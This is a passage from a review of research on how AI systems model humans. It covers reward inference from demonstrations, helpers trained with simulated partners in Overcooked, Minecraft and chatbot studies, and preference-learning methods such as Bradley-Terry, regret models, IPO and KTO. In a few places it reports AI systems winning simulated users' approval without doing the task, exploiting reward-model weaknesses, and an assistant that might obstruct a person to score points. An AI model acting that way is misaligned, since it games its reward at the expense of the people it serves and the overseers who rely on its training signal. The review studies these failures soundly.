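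Even a mixture with α at 0.01 or 0.99 predicted far better than a pure model, which suggests why better prediction didn't help. Suppose a pure model gives some step a probability of one in a billion, and the other model gives it one in four. If the person takes that step, the pure model's log loss is 20.7. Mixing in 1% of the other model raises the probability to about one in 400 and cuts the loss to 6.0. Much of the improvement could therefore come from no longer assigning extremely low probabilities to a few steps the person took, which needn't reveal anything about what the person wants.

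Milli and Dragan attribute the rest of the shortfall to "unknown unknowns", meaning other ways in which people depart from the model. The term does little to explain the shortfall, but another experiment in *Showing versus Doing* illustrates what such a departure can look like. In it, 59 people moved to one of three possible goals, and half of them were trying to show a partner which one it was. The teaching model correctly predicted that these teachers would approach two of the goals by the less ambiguous route. They did so in 1.82 out of 3 rounds on average, compared with 1.05 for the other participants. For the third goal, in the corner, the model predicted no difference between the groups. Yet the teachers zigzagged towards it more than three times as often as the others, perhaps to look as if they were heading straight for it. A robot that relied on the model would have to treat the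 zigzag as noise or as evidence of something else.

### How much noise the robots expected

The robots' noise levels may also matter. Milli and Dragan took their parameters from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, in which Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) chose values that made the simulated routes look like people's. This is looser than a statistical fit, so a better-calibrated pedagogic robot might do better.

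The 2018 paper also uses two different values of β for literal behaviour. Its simulated people who are just doing the task have a β of 12.5, so they almost never step on a tile that loses them 2 points when a tile with no penalty is just as convenient. But its literal observer assumes a β of about 0.33, which makes the penalized step half as likely as the other. The simulated teachers have a β of 1. Milli and Dragan don't specify which of the two literal values their literal robot assumed. If it was 0.33, that robot both ignored teaching and assumed more noise than the pedagogic robot did. Its robustness could then come as much from the assumed noise as from the literal reading.

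### People who watched the same routes

Ho and colleagues also showed the 464 demonstrations to about 1,850 new people, who each watched one and judged which colours were safe. Half were told beforehand that the demonstrator was trying to show them the safe colours, whether or not this was true. The other half were told nothing about the demonstrator's intentions.

Observers had 1.5 times the odds of answering correctly when the demonstrator was trying to teach. Expecting to be taught multiplied the odds by 1.14, a small effect that was only just significant, and raised observers' confidence by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale. The fuller analysis in *Communication in Action* found no significant interaction between the demonstrator's intent and the observer's expectation. So there was no clear sign that observers did worse by expecting a lesson from someone who was just doing the task, which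 is the mistake a literal robot avoids.

Ho and colleagues also ran literal and pedagogic computer observers on the same human demonstrations, and report the same general pattern as for the human observers. This is hard to reconcile with Milli and Dragan's result. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because Milli and Dragan count a guess as correct only if all three colours are right, while Ho and colleagues score each colour separately, so an observer who is right about two of the three gets credit for both. The parameters may also differ. Either way, the literal robot's advantage on these demonstrations looks uncertain.

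Ho and colleagues then ran a second study with 80 new demonstrators and 320 new observers. Green "jumper" tiles could throw the dot two squares forward instead of one. The jumpers worked three-quarters of the time on some rounds and a quarter of the time on others, and observers had to say which kind of round it was. Teachers used the jumpers more often, even where a failed jump would land them on a red tile that took away 10 points. Taking this risk was informative because someone would normally try to jump over a red tile only if the jumpers usually worked.

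Observers who watched teachers had more than twice the odds of answering correctly. Telling observers to expect teaching made no difference, whichever kind of demonstrator they watched. The researchers note that this task had only two possible answers, compared with eight rewards in the earlier one, which left less room for interpretation to matter. The observers were also learning how the tiles worked, not what anybody wanted.

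### The amount of evidence

The finding that reading demonstrations literally is safer with real demonstrators comes from 58 people, one small grid and one model of teaching. The 29 people who were trying to teach gave eight demonstrations each, for a total of 232. If a robot is right about 80% of the time, 232 independent demonstrations would give its accuracy to within about 5 percentage points either way. The actual estimate is less precise because demonstrations from the same person are not independent. The data could probably have revealed a ten-point advantage for the pedagogic robot, but not a two-point one.

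Nobody seems to have repeated the two-robot comparison with new demonstrators. The cooking pilot by Malik and colleagues, which used five recipes, tended towards the opposite result, but its participants could see what the robot did and respond. The teachers on the coloured grid never saw a learner misunderstand them, whereas the owner of a household robot would.

The evidence that teaching itself helps is stronger. Ho and colleagues trained a standard reward-inference program, which assumes that nobody is teaching, on both sets of demonstrations. It recovered the rewards more accurately from the demonstrations meant to teach. In the jumper study, too, a literal computer observer learned more from people who were trying to teach. Milli and Dragan therefore suggest working on robots that are easy to teach, even if that means keeping them simple.

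### Moving a model towards the truth

Hong and colleagues have human data that favour more accurate models. Ten people played Lunar Lander, the game used in their simulations. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was away from the centre. The researchers pooled the flights, trained a program to imitate them, and treated this imitation as the true person.

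They then gave the machine a series of human models, each a blend of the imitation and a nearly optimal pilot:

assumed behaviour = α × imitation of the players + (1 − α) × nearly optimal pilot

As α rose, the model came closer to the true behaviour and the error in the pad's inferred position fell. A nearly correct model never produced a badly wrong answer. A reverse test kept the assumed pilot optimal and made the true one more and more like the human players. Again, small differences in behaviour came with small errors in the inferred reward.

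Milli and Dragan blended two models in the same way, but their more accurate blend didn't improve the robot's guesses. In Hong and colleagues' blend, one of the two models was the true one. As α rises, the optimal pilot's share of the blend falls and all of the model's errors shrink together, including the misjudged gravity that puts the pad in the wrong place. At α = 1 the model is perfect, and with enough data the inference has to succeed as long as different pad positions lead to different behaviour. A blend of the literal and pedagogic models can fit people better without ever becoming correct, since neither model includes the zigzags or whatever else the teachers were doing.

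Designers who add psychology to a model are rarely moving straight towards the truth. Suppose that players fire the engine in short bursts and come down 3 metres short of the pad. The machine sees where they land:

| Assumed human model | Models the bursts? | Error in the pad's position |
|---|---|---|
| Players land on the pad | No | 3 metres |
| Players land on the pad | Yes | 3 metres |
| Players land 1 metre beyond the pad | Yes | 4 metres |
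| Players land 3 metres short of the pad | Yes | 0 |

The bursts affect every second of the flight, so the model in the third row could predict the controls much better than the one in the first row, but it still gives a worse answer. Hong and colleagues' test can't produce this case because every model in it lies on the line between the optimal pilot and the truth.

Two other features made the test easier than it would be with real overseers. The study pooled ten players into a single imitated pilot, so differences between them did not affect the inference. The machine also learned from behaviour that the imitation generated, so any flaw in the imitation was treated as human behaviour. The study is therefore closer to a simulation with a realistic bias than to a test on people. It is still useful evidence against the worry that a tiny error in the human model will ruin the inference, which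 Hong and colleagues had proved possible in theory.

### Routes that resemble one another

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) changes how the noisy-rational model handles options that are nearly the same, without adding any human failing to the model. If a person can pass an obstacle by one route on the left or one on the right, and both are equally good, the noisy-rational model gives each a probability of 50%. If two more routes are added on the right that hardly differ from the first, the probability of going left drops to 25%, although the person still faces essentially a choice between left and right. A robot arm has a continuum of possible movements, so this problem arises all the time.

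Their model, called LESS, divides each option's weight by the number of options like it:

P(c | r) ∝ exp(r(c)) / (total similarity of c to all the options)

The similarity between two routes falls along a bell curve as they differ more in features such as length or distance from the obstacle. The width of the curve is calculated from the available routes, so the model has no extra parameter to estimate from the person's behaviour.

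Bobu and colleagues tested this on 77 people, who chose a route across a grid on a web page. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. A separate group of 37 people saw three good routes on the right and one on the left, and 41% of them went left. Based on the first group's choices, the noisy-rational model predicts 23% and LESS predicts 47.5%. The observed 41% differed significantly from the noisy-rational prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4).

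The test overstates the evidence because it treats the 47.5% as exact, when it comes from only 40 people. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the p-value for the noisy-rational prediction to between 0.05 and 0.08. People also preferred one of the three routes on the right, which neither model predicted.

The noisy-rational model draws conclusions of different strength from equally informative choices, which is a problem for reward inference. Suppose there is one route on the left and three nearly identical routes on the right. A person prefers one side by 2 units, β is 1, and the robot's prior gives each side an equal chance of being the preferred one.

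| Route the person takes | Belief that they prefer that side, noisy-rational model | Belief, LESS |
|---|---|---|
| The one on the left | 94% | 88% |
| One of the three on the right | 77% | 88% |

The noisy-rational robot learns too much from a route with few similar alternatives and too little from a route with many. Lowering β would weaken its inferences from both routes but wouldn't remove the imbalance.

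In simulations with eight possible rewards and 1,200 sets of demonstrations for each type of person, Bobu and colleagues found that each model inferred rewards best, on average, from people who followed it. A correct model should do this, so the result supports LESS only to the extent that real people resemble LESS. For some rewards, the wrong model still did better. In one set of demonstrations, two routes passed close to an obstacle and the others kept away from it. The LESS robot remained uncertain between two explanations. The noisy-rational robot almost ignored the two close routes because they had many neighbours, and became confident of the right answer. If the misleading routes had been the ones with few neighbours, it would have been just as confident of a wrong answer.

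LESS also depends on knowing which features make routes seem alike to the person. LESS still did better than the noisy-rational model when the simulated people judged similarity partly by each route's average position and the robot didn't know this. Bobu and colleagues concede that LESS could lose its advantage if a feature missing from the robot's list made every route look different to the person.

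Finally, 12 people guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug, keeping it close to a table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. The robot can't evaluate every possible movement, so it compares each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. Bobu and colleagues drew ten samples at each of several sizes and measured how much the robot's conclusions varied between them. With one demonstration of the laptop task, LESS was more consistent when the samples contained 10, 30 or 100 movements, and the two models were about equal at 300 and 1,000. The table task gave similar results, but the body task didn't.

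When the robot learned from all 12 people at once, the noisy-rational model was the more consistent of the two. Bobu and colleagues think this is because at least one of the 12 demonstrations is likely to have few neighbours, and that demonstration dominates the result whichever alternatives the robot samples. The model's consistency could therefore come from relying mainly on one person. The researchers had no true reward to compare with the robot's conclusions, so they couldn't tell which model was more accurate.

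## Experiments with AI partners trained on models of people

A designer can also use a human model to train a helper, rather than to infer a reward. The helper practises with a simulated person and then works with real people, and how well they do together is a test of the simulation. The risk is that training reinforces anything that works on the simulated person, including tricks that don't work on real people. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes how simulated users built from language models often agree with an assistant's mistakes, so the assistant can learn to win their approval without doing the task.

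A wrong model of the human tends to do more harm in teamwork than in competition, where an opponent's bad play only makes winning easier. For example, a helper might choose between a joint plan, worth 8 points if the person plays their part and 1 if they don't, and a solo plan worth 4 either way. The joint plan is better only if the person plays their part more than 43% of the time. A helper that has practised only with copies of itself has only had partners who play their part, so it picks the joint plan with everyone.

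### Practising with an imitation of people

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, plate the soup and deliver it for 20 points. The AI helper knows the scoring rule, so it has no reward to infer and only needs to anticipate its partner.

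The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used half the data to train a neural network to imitate people by predicting their next move from the current situation. This imitation sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into the other cook, so they made it take a random action whenever it had stood in one place for three steps. They trained one helper with this imitation, another with copies of itself, and a third with a small population of AI cooks that learned together.

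Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one kind of helper. The helper that had practised with the imitation beat both others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Overall, it did significantly better than the self-trained helper (p = 0.01) and the population-trained one (p < 0.01). In one kitchen, self-trained helpers used only the top pot and waited for the person to empty it while the person was filling the bottom one.

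A poor imitation could still do harm. Carroll and colleagues also tried a planner that treated the imitation's moves as certain, and tested it with a second imitation made from the other half of the data. The planner did well when it had the exact model of its partner, but it got stuck in loops with the second imitation. Treating the predicted moves as certain is the same overconfidence that makes a high β dangerous in reward inference.

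Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their main result. The imitation behaves more erratically than a trained AI cook, so it may have helped just by exposing the helper to a wider range of situations, rather than by resembling people. They thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training a helper through self-play on arbitrary kitchens.

### Varied partners without human data

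Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind got better results without human data in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained 32 AI cooks separately, each by playing with itself. Because they learned separately, the cooks could settle on different habits, such as which way to walk round a ring-shaped kitchen. The researchers saved three versions of each cook: one from before training, one at about half its final score, and one fully trained. The helper practised with all 96 versions.

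In the experiment, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with changing partners and earned 10 cents per soup. People delivered more soups with the helper trained with varied partners than with one trained with an imitation of people (p < 0.001). They also delivered more with the imitation-trained helper than with a self-trained one, as in the earlier study. Judging by the test statistics, the first gap was about 1.7 times the second. People also preferred the helper trained with varied partners to the imitation-trained one, though this difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

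The range of skill mattered more than the number of partners, as tests with artificial partners showed:

| Practice partners | Soups delivered with an imitation of people | Soups delivered with an untrained AI cook |
|---|---|---|
| 32 cooks, three skill levels each | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| 4 cooks, three skill levels each | 8.4 | Not reported |
| 32 fully trained cooks with varied network designs | 7.0 | 3.2 |
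| 32 fully trained cooks | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The AI helper did better after practising with four simulated cooks at three skill levels than after practising with 32 experts. It also did much worse with real people if it had practised only with experts. People in the study stood still for most of each game, which a fully trained cook rarely does but a beginner might.

This comparison doesn't cleanly test variety against realism, because Strouse and colleagues used a single imitation based on five recorded games per kitchen, compared with about 16 for Carroll and colleagues. A better imitation, or several imitations of different people, might have closed the gap. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining human-like play with variety.

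### More kitchens and harder recipes

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, they trained a helper by self-play, with no other partners, on kitchens randomly generated from up to 10¹⁷ possible layouts. The helper still scored higher with real people than helpers that had practised with varied partners in one kitchen. So the rival explanation was at least partly right, since training in a wide range of situations can replace a good deal of knowledge about people.

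Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, similarly conclude that the game *Overcooked* is unsuitable for measuring coordination. They find that helpers fail with new partners mainly because they end up in situations they never saw in training. In the researchers' own, harder version, seeing every situation in training is not enough for helpers to coordinate with new partners.

Human data was more useful in a more complex kitchen. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) added a kitchen with both onion and tomato soup, where one wrong ingredient can ruin a dish, and tested nine helpers with 80 people. Of the existing methods, training with an imitation of people worked best in this kitchen, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues found. The partners produced by one method for generating variety never learned to make tomato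 soup, and the helper trained with them did badly with people who wanted to make it.

The best of the nine helpers used both AI and human games. Liang and colleagues trained a network on games between AI cooks to generate new styles of play, then adjusted it with a few dozen human games so that it generated mostly human-like styles. The resulting helper beat the best existing method by 60% in one kitchen and 43% in the other.

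Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained a helper with varied partners in varied kitchens, again without human data. In tests with 73 people, it outscored five other helpers, including the one Jha and colleagues had trained by self-play. None of the six had practised with an imitation of people, so the study doesn't show whether human data would still have helped.

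### A helper that has to work out the goal

In these cooking experiments, the helper already knows what counts as success. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets up an assistance game in which the helper has to help a person build a house in the block-building game *Minecraft* without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, compared with a handful of recipes in the cooking games of Malik and colleagues. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

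The assistant's neural network estimates which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search program uses these estimates to choose an action. To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated builder, and they compared eight:

- Two maximise the reward. One of them approximates the noisy-rational model, and the other plans ahead like AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess.
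- Three imitate people, using 18 recorded building sessions by five players. One learned from sessions in which the player built alone, one from sessions with an expert human assistant, and one from both.
- Three combine one of these imitations with planning, so that they choose actions that are both human-like and useful.

The table shows how well four of them predicted the moves of people building alone and how much of a house each built by itself.

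| Simulated builder | Log loss per move | Built after 3 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-rational | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| AlphaZero-style planner | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning, all sessions | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The noisy-rational builder predicted people's moves very badly. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, it gave a typical human move a probability of about 1 in 200,000. The game has a little over 20,000 possible actions, so guessing at random would have been more accurate. The model assigned high probability to moves that people didn't make. But the comparison includes only one noise level, and a noisier version would at least have avoided such extreme losses.

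Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each builder and tested each assistant with all eight. The two reward-maximising builders produced the worst assistants, and the builders that combined imitation with planning produced the best overall. Pure imitation was slightly better at predicting the next move, but its small errors add up over a long session, so it builds much more slowly than people do and gives a misleading picture of the whole session.

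This ranking comes from tests with simulated builders, three of which themselves combined imitation with planning. Only one of the eight assistants was later tested with real people, so there is no direct evidence of how the others would have done.

In that study, 16 people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the chosen assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert, in varying order. People placed or broke significantly fewer blocks with the chosen assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation of an expert and 4.0 for the real expert. Participants were impressed that the chosen assistant learned from corrections: when someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

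The assistants' performance also depended heavily on the learning method. With the same simulated builder, assistants trained by a standard method built at most 7% of the house, while those trained by the new method built 27%. Poor performance by an assistant therefore doesn't prove that its human model is bad.

### Language models as simulated users

Chatbot developers now often train assistants on conversations with simulated users, usually language models told to play the part of a person. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, changed only the simulated user. The plainest version had an instruction to role-play and a goal, such as rewriting a text. Another began with real people's opening messages, and another had personality descriptions such as "impatient". The most realistic was a language model further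 trained on messages that people had sent to two OpenAI models.

They tested the resulting assistants on a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations, with other language models as judges. They also asked 283 people to write something with two assistants side by side and choose the better answer at each turn. The table shows how often each assistant beat the version without this training.

| Simulated user in training | Wins on the benchmark | Wins with real people |
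|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play after real opening messages | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-play with personalities | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Trained on real messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training an assistant with a model that simply role-played a user gave no detectable benefit with real people. In simulation, that assistant scored 88.5 out of 100 with the role-playing user it had practised on, but only 72.9 with a simulated user trained on real messages. The assistant that had practised with this more realistic user scored at least 82 with either. Suh and colleagues think role-playing models are too cooperative and predictable, whereas people skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get annoyed.

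Basing the role-playing users on larger or newer models didn't produce significantly better assistants, but enlarging the simulated user trained on real messages raised the benchmark win rate from 68% to 75%. Training with the more realistic users helped most in creative writing and made no significant difference in maths and coding, where success depends less on how the user behaves. All the assistants had only 3 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest chatbots.

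Studies that use simulated users only to test assistants find similar faults. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 real users on customer-service tasks and finds that the simulators make the tasks too easy. But *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, finds that tests with simulated users overestimate assistants' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimate it on the hardest. In *ChatBench* (2025), a simulator failed to reproduce people's mistakes until the researchers trained it on real conversations.

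### Realism, variety and simplicity

Simplicity alone was no advantage in these experiments. A copy of the helper, a noisy-rational builder and a chatbot told to act like a user are all easy to make, but they were poor preparation for real people because they were too competent or too predictable, not because they were simple. The 96 simulated cooks of Strouse and colleagues also contain no psychology, and they worked well because many of them were bad at cooking. They resemble a noisy-rational model with a low β more than a detailed theory of human bias.

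Realism and variety are harder to separate, because a model trained on many real people is also varied. The most important factor seems to have been whether the simulated people, as a group, did the things that real people do. In a small kitchen, artificial cooks can do most of these things by chance. When there were two soups to choose from, one artificial population left out one of them, and human data became useful. In the chatbot study, invented personalities gave no detectable improvement over real opening messages. *SimulatorArena* (2025), however, finds that user profiles bring a simulator's judgements of assistants closer to people's.

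### Good help from a wrong goal

A helper can score well with real people without knowing what they want. In *Overcooked* the designers supply the reward, and in the chatbot study the judges that scored each training conversation could see the user's goal. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward and doesn't infer preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows that when a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, a helper trained by that method adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless.

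Even when the helper has to infer the goal, it can score well despite inferring the wrong one, as it could on Shah and colleagues' grids. Suppose a house has 100 blocks, of which 90 are the same in every plan and 10 form a roof that is either red or blue. If the person wants a red roof and the helper infers blue, it can still place 90 of the 100 blocks correctly.

| Assistant's belief | What it builds | Points | Log loss on the roof colour |
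|---|---|---|---|
| 99% red | Everything, with a red roof | 100 | 0.01 |
| 50% red | Everything except the roof | 90 | 0.69 |
| 1% red | Everything, with a blue roof | 80 | 4.61 |

The last assistant is almost certain of the wrong colour and still earns 80% of the points. Laidlaw and colleagues designed their game to include jobs like this. Digging a foundation, for example, takes little knowledge of the plan. They ranked the simulated builders by how much of the house got built and how many actions the person needed, so the ranking doesn't show which builder led to the most accurate beliefs about the house.

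Some assistants help by predicting what people will type, without inferring their goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a programming assistant to write only the text that a language model can predict with high confidence, and to leave the design decisions to the person.

The score can also reward the wrong kind of help. Some of the weaker *Minecraft* assistants earned points only for blocks they placed themselves, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might stop the person from building so it could place the blocks itself. To do this, it would need to know exactly which house the person wanted.

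## Experiments with human comparisons and language models

Developers usually train a chatbot's reward model on overseers' comparisons of answers, using the Bradley–Terry model to turn these comparisons into scores. They then train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, so the human model's errors about the overseers can affect the chatbot's behaviour.

### What the Bradley–Terry model leaves out

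The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, as if all the overseers were one person. Suppose 70% of them mildly prefer short answers, by 1 unit, and the other 30% badly need detail and prefer long answers by 5 units. If they all choose with β = 1, they pick the short answer 51% of the time, and the fitted scores put short answers slightly ahead. But long answers are worth 0.8 units more on average across the overseers. The strong preference gets too little weight because people with a 1-unit preference already choose the answer they prefer 73% of the time, and people with a 5-unit preference can't choose theirs more than 100% of the time. Whether the average is a fair way to combine people's interests is a separate question.

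People also take shortcuts when they compare things with several qualities. Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, simulate a rule that the psychologist Amos Tversky studied in the 1960s. It works like take-the-best, the rule of thumb for comparing cities, except that the person also ignores differences too small to notice. Suppose that an overseer checks accuracy, ignores differences of up to 0.2, and then goes by friendliness:

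| Answer | Accuracy | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.3 |

This overseer prefers A to B and B to C because the preferred answer in each pair is friendlier and the gap in accuracy is too small to notice. But they prefer C to A, where the accuracy gap of 0.3 is large enough to notice. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The Bradley–Terry model fits it best by giving all three answers the same score, so the scores don't show that the overseer cares most about accuracy.

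Some overseers may choose answers to teach the system rather than to report which answer they like. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people who believed that their choices would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to instil a norm. The Bradley–Terry model treats such choices as reports of what people prefer.

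### Adding up rewards or judging decisions

When people compare two stretches of behaviour, such as two clips of a robot driving, researchers also have to decide what it is that people compare. The usual assumption is that they add up the rewards in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Where actions have predictable results, this shortfall, or regret, is

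regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from that point on.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for each step until it reaches its destination. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in another it takes two steps away. The van loses 2 points in each clip, so the sum-of-rewards model predicts that people will be evenly split between them. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, because the van has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. At β = 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

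Knox and colleagues tested both models on a 10-by-10 delivery map. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and roads, coins and roadblocks changed the score by a point or two. They taught people these rewards as sums of money, then showed each person 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The log loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the sum-of-rewards model and 0.69 for guessing. Neither model predicted individual choices well, since these losses are equivalent to always giving the actual choice a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively.

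The regret model also led to better inferences. With about 180 comparisons or more, the rewards inferred under both models produced near-optimal driving. With 18 to 91 comparisons, the regret model succeeded more often, even though Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of clips specifically to help the simpler model. Without that batch, the rewards inferred under the simpler model produced worse driving than acting at random.

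Here, the regret model, which is psychologically richer, was better at both prediction and inference. But it has no extra parameters to estimate from the data. It replaces one quantity in the noisy-rational formula with another, so it adds realism without the usual increase in variance. It does need more computation, because the machine has to work out the best behaviour for every candidate reward, which Knox and colleagues could only approximate. The regret model also assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it, and it still performed better on a map that was designed to make this difficult.

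It has an advantage partly because judgements of regret reveal more than preferences between outcomes. Suppose a gamble wins some amount or loses 10 with equal probability, and declining it is worth 0. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who reliably prefers the better outcome ranks winning above declining and declining above losing in both cases, so we can't tell from their choices which prize is on offer. Someone who judges the decision prefers taking the gamble when the prize is 11 and declining it when the prize is 9, whatever the outcome.

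### What the machine learns from the wrong assumption

If people judge by regret and the machine assumes they add up rewards, it infers the wrong quantity, but this is often harmless. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the machine learns the "advantage" of each action, which is 0 for the best action in a situation and negative for any other, by the amount of reward lost by choosing it. If the machine treats advantages as rewards, the highest total it can get is 0, and it gets that only by always choosing a best action. It also learns faster than it would from the true reward, because it can tell immediately after each step whether that step was a mistake.

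Errors in the other numbers don't change what the machine ends up doing, as long as the highest number in every situation is 0 and belongs only to the best actions. But the machine can't tell from comparisons between clips of equal length whether it has added a constant to every step, so the highest number may not be 0. In the van example, the advantage is 0 for a step towards the destination and −2 for a step away. If the machine learns both numbers 1.5 too high, they become 1.5 and −0.5, and a van that shuttles back and forth gains 1 point every two steps without ever delivering anything.

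Knox and colleagues compared two uses of the learned numbers in 1,080 simulated runs: treating them as rewards, or taking the action with the highest number. The results differed in 75 runs. In 73 of these, as the researchers had predicted, the better method depended on whether going round in a circle gained or lost points and whether the task should end. Adding clips that continue after the task has finished, with zero reward, brought the highest number in each situation closer to 0 but didn't fully solve the problem. The researchers warn against relying on the simpler model because it can still arbitrarily bias the machine towards finishing a task or never finishing it.

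The choice between these two models matters less for chatbots, because developers usually treat each answer as a single step and don't add up rewards over a conversation. In that case, both models lead to the same training procedure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the difference to matter more when developers train language models on longer sequences of decisions.

The researchers also tried changing the people instead of the model. In one experiment, they taught people to calculate either regret or total reward and to compare clips on that basis. Both groups followed their assigned model more closely than an untrained group did, but only the regret group's comparisons led to better inferred rewards. When people moved to a new game after the training, only the total-reward group still followed its model more closely. The regret group reported more trouble concentrating, perhaps because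 regret is harder to work out. So one practical advantage of a crude model is that people can learn to behave as it assumes.

### IPO: dropping the Bradley–Terry model

The second round of chatbot training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the chatbot may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. If τ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

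new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(score / τ)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims for the same result without training a separate reward model, but it still relies on the Bradley–Terry model. If all the overseers prefer A to B, the best-fitting scores for A and B are infinitely far apart, and no penalty can balance an infinite difference. When only a few overseers compare each pair, they often all agree even when wider opinion is divided.

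Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the probability that an answer wins a comparison as its score, instead of converting that probability into a Bradley–Terry reward. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes IPO as a remedy for overfitting in DPO and similar methods. The general solution in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes it possible to compare the two approaches. Suppose the original model gives A and B equal probability, both are equally common in the data, and τ = 1:

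| Overseers who prefer A | Probability of A after training with Bradley–Terry | Probability of A after IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 62% |
| 100% | 100% | 62% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because τ has a different meaning when scores can't exceed 1. The important comparison is the effect of a stronger penalty. With τ = 10, 90% agreement moves the Bradley–Terry result only to 55%, but unanimous agreement still moves it to 100%. Under IPO with the same τ, unanimous agreement gives 51%.

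*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two approximations in standard training: turning comparisons into a score for each answer, and relying on a reward model for answers unlike those it learned from. DPO avoids the second, while the general approach behind IPO addresses both. IPO is cruder than the standard method in one sense, because it assumes nothing about how overseers turn rewards into choices, but it also does not infer a reward. In the example of overseers who want short or detailed answers, IPO still slightly favours short answers, because they win 51% of comparisons.

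The cap on IPO's scores can also leave a bad answer ahead. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), IPO can reach zero loss while the losing answer stays more probable, if the original model favoured it strongly enough. At τ = 1, IPO multiplies a unanimous winner's odds against the loser by about 1.65. If the loser started out twice as probable, the winner ends up with 45% of their combined probability. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO limits the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not how far each one moves. Both could become much less likely while a third answer, which no overseer has seen, takes their place.

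### KTO: borrowing from prospect theory

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses ideas from psychology to train language models. It is named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory. In that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, weigh losses more heavily than gains (loss aversion), and become less sensitive to further changes as gains or losses grow. KTO needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer, which is easier to collect than a comparison.

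KTO measures how much training has raised each answer's log-probability and subtracts a reference point based on the average change. It then passes the result through an S-shaped curve, so that large changes count for progressively less. It weights desirable and undesirable answers separately.

*KTO* (2024) reports results as good as or better than those of methods trained on comparisons, and suggests that such methods work partly because they reflect human biases. The comparison can't show that modelling human psychology produced these results, because KTO also changes the type of label and the shape of the loss. The S-shaped curve also has a statistical benefit. If an answer labelled desirable is 5 units below the reference point, KTO gives it about 3% of the influence of an answer at the reference point, whereas a logarithmic loss like DPO's would give it about twice the influence. Some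 of these low-scoring answers will be mislabelled, so ignoring them may help whether or not people think as prospect theory describes.

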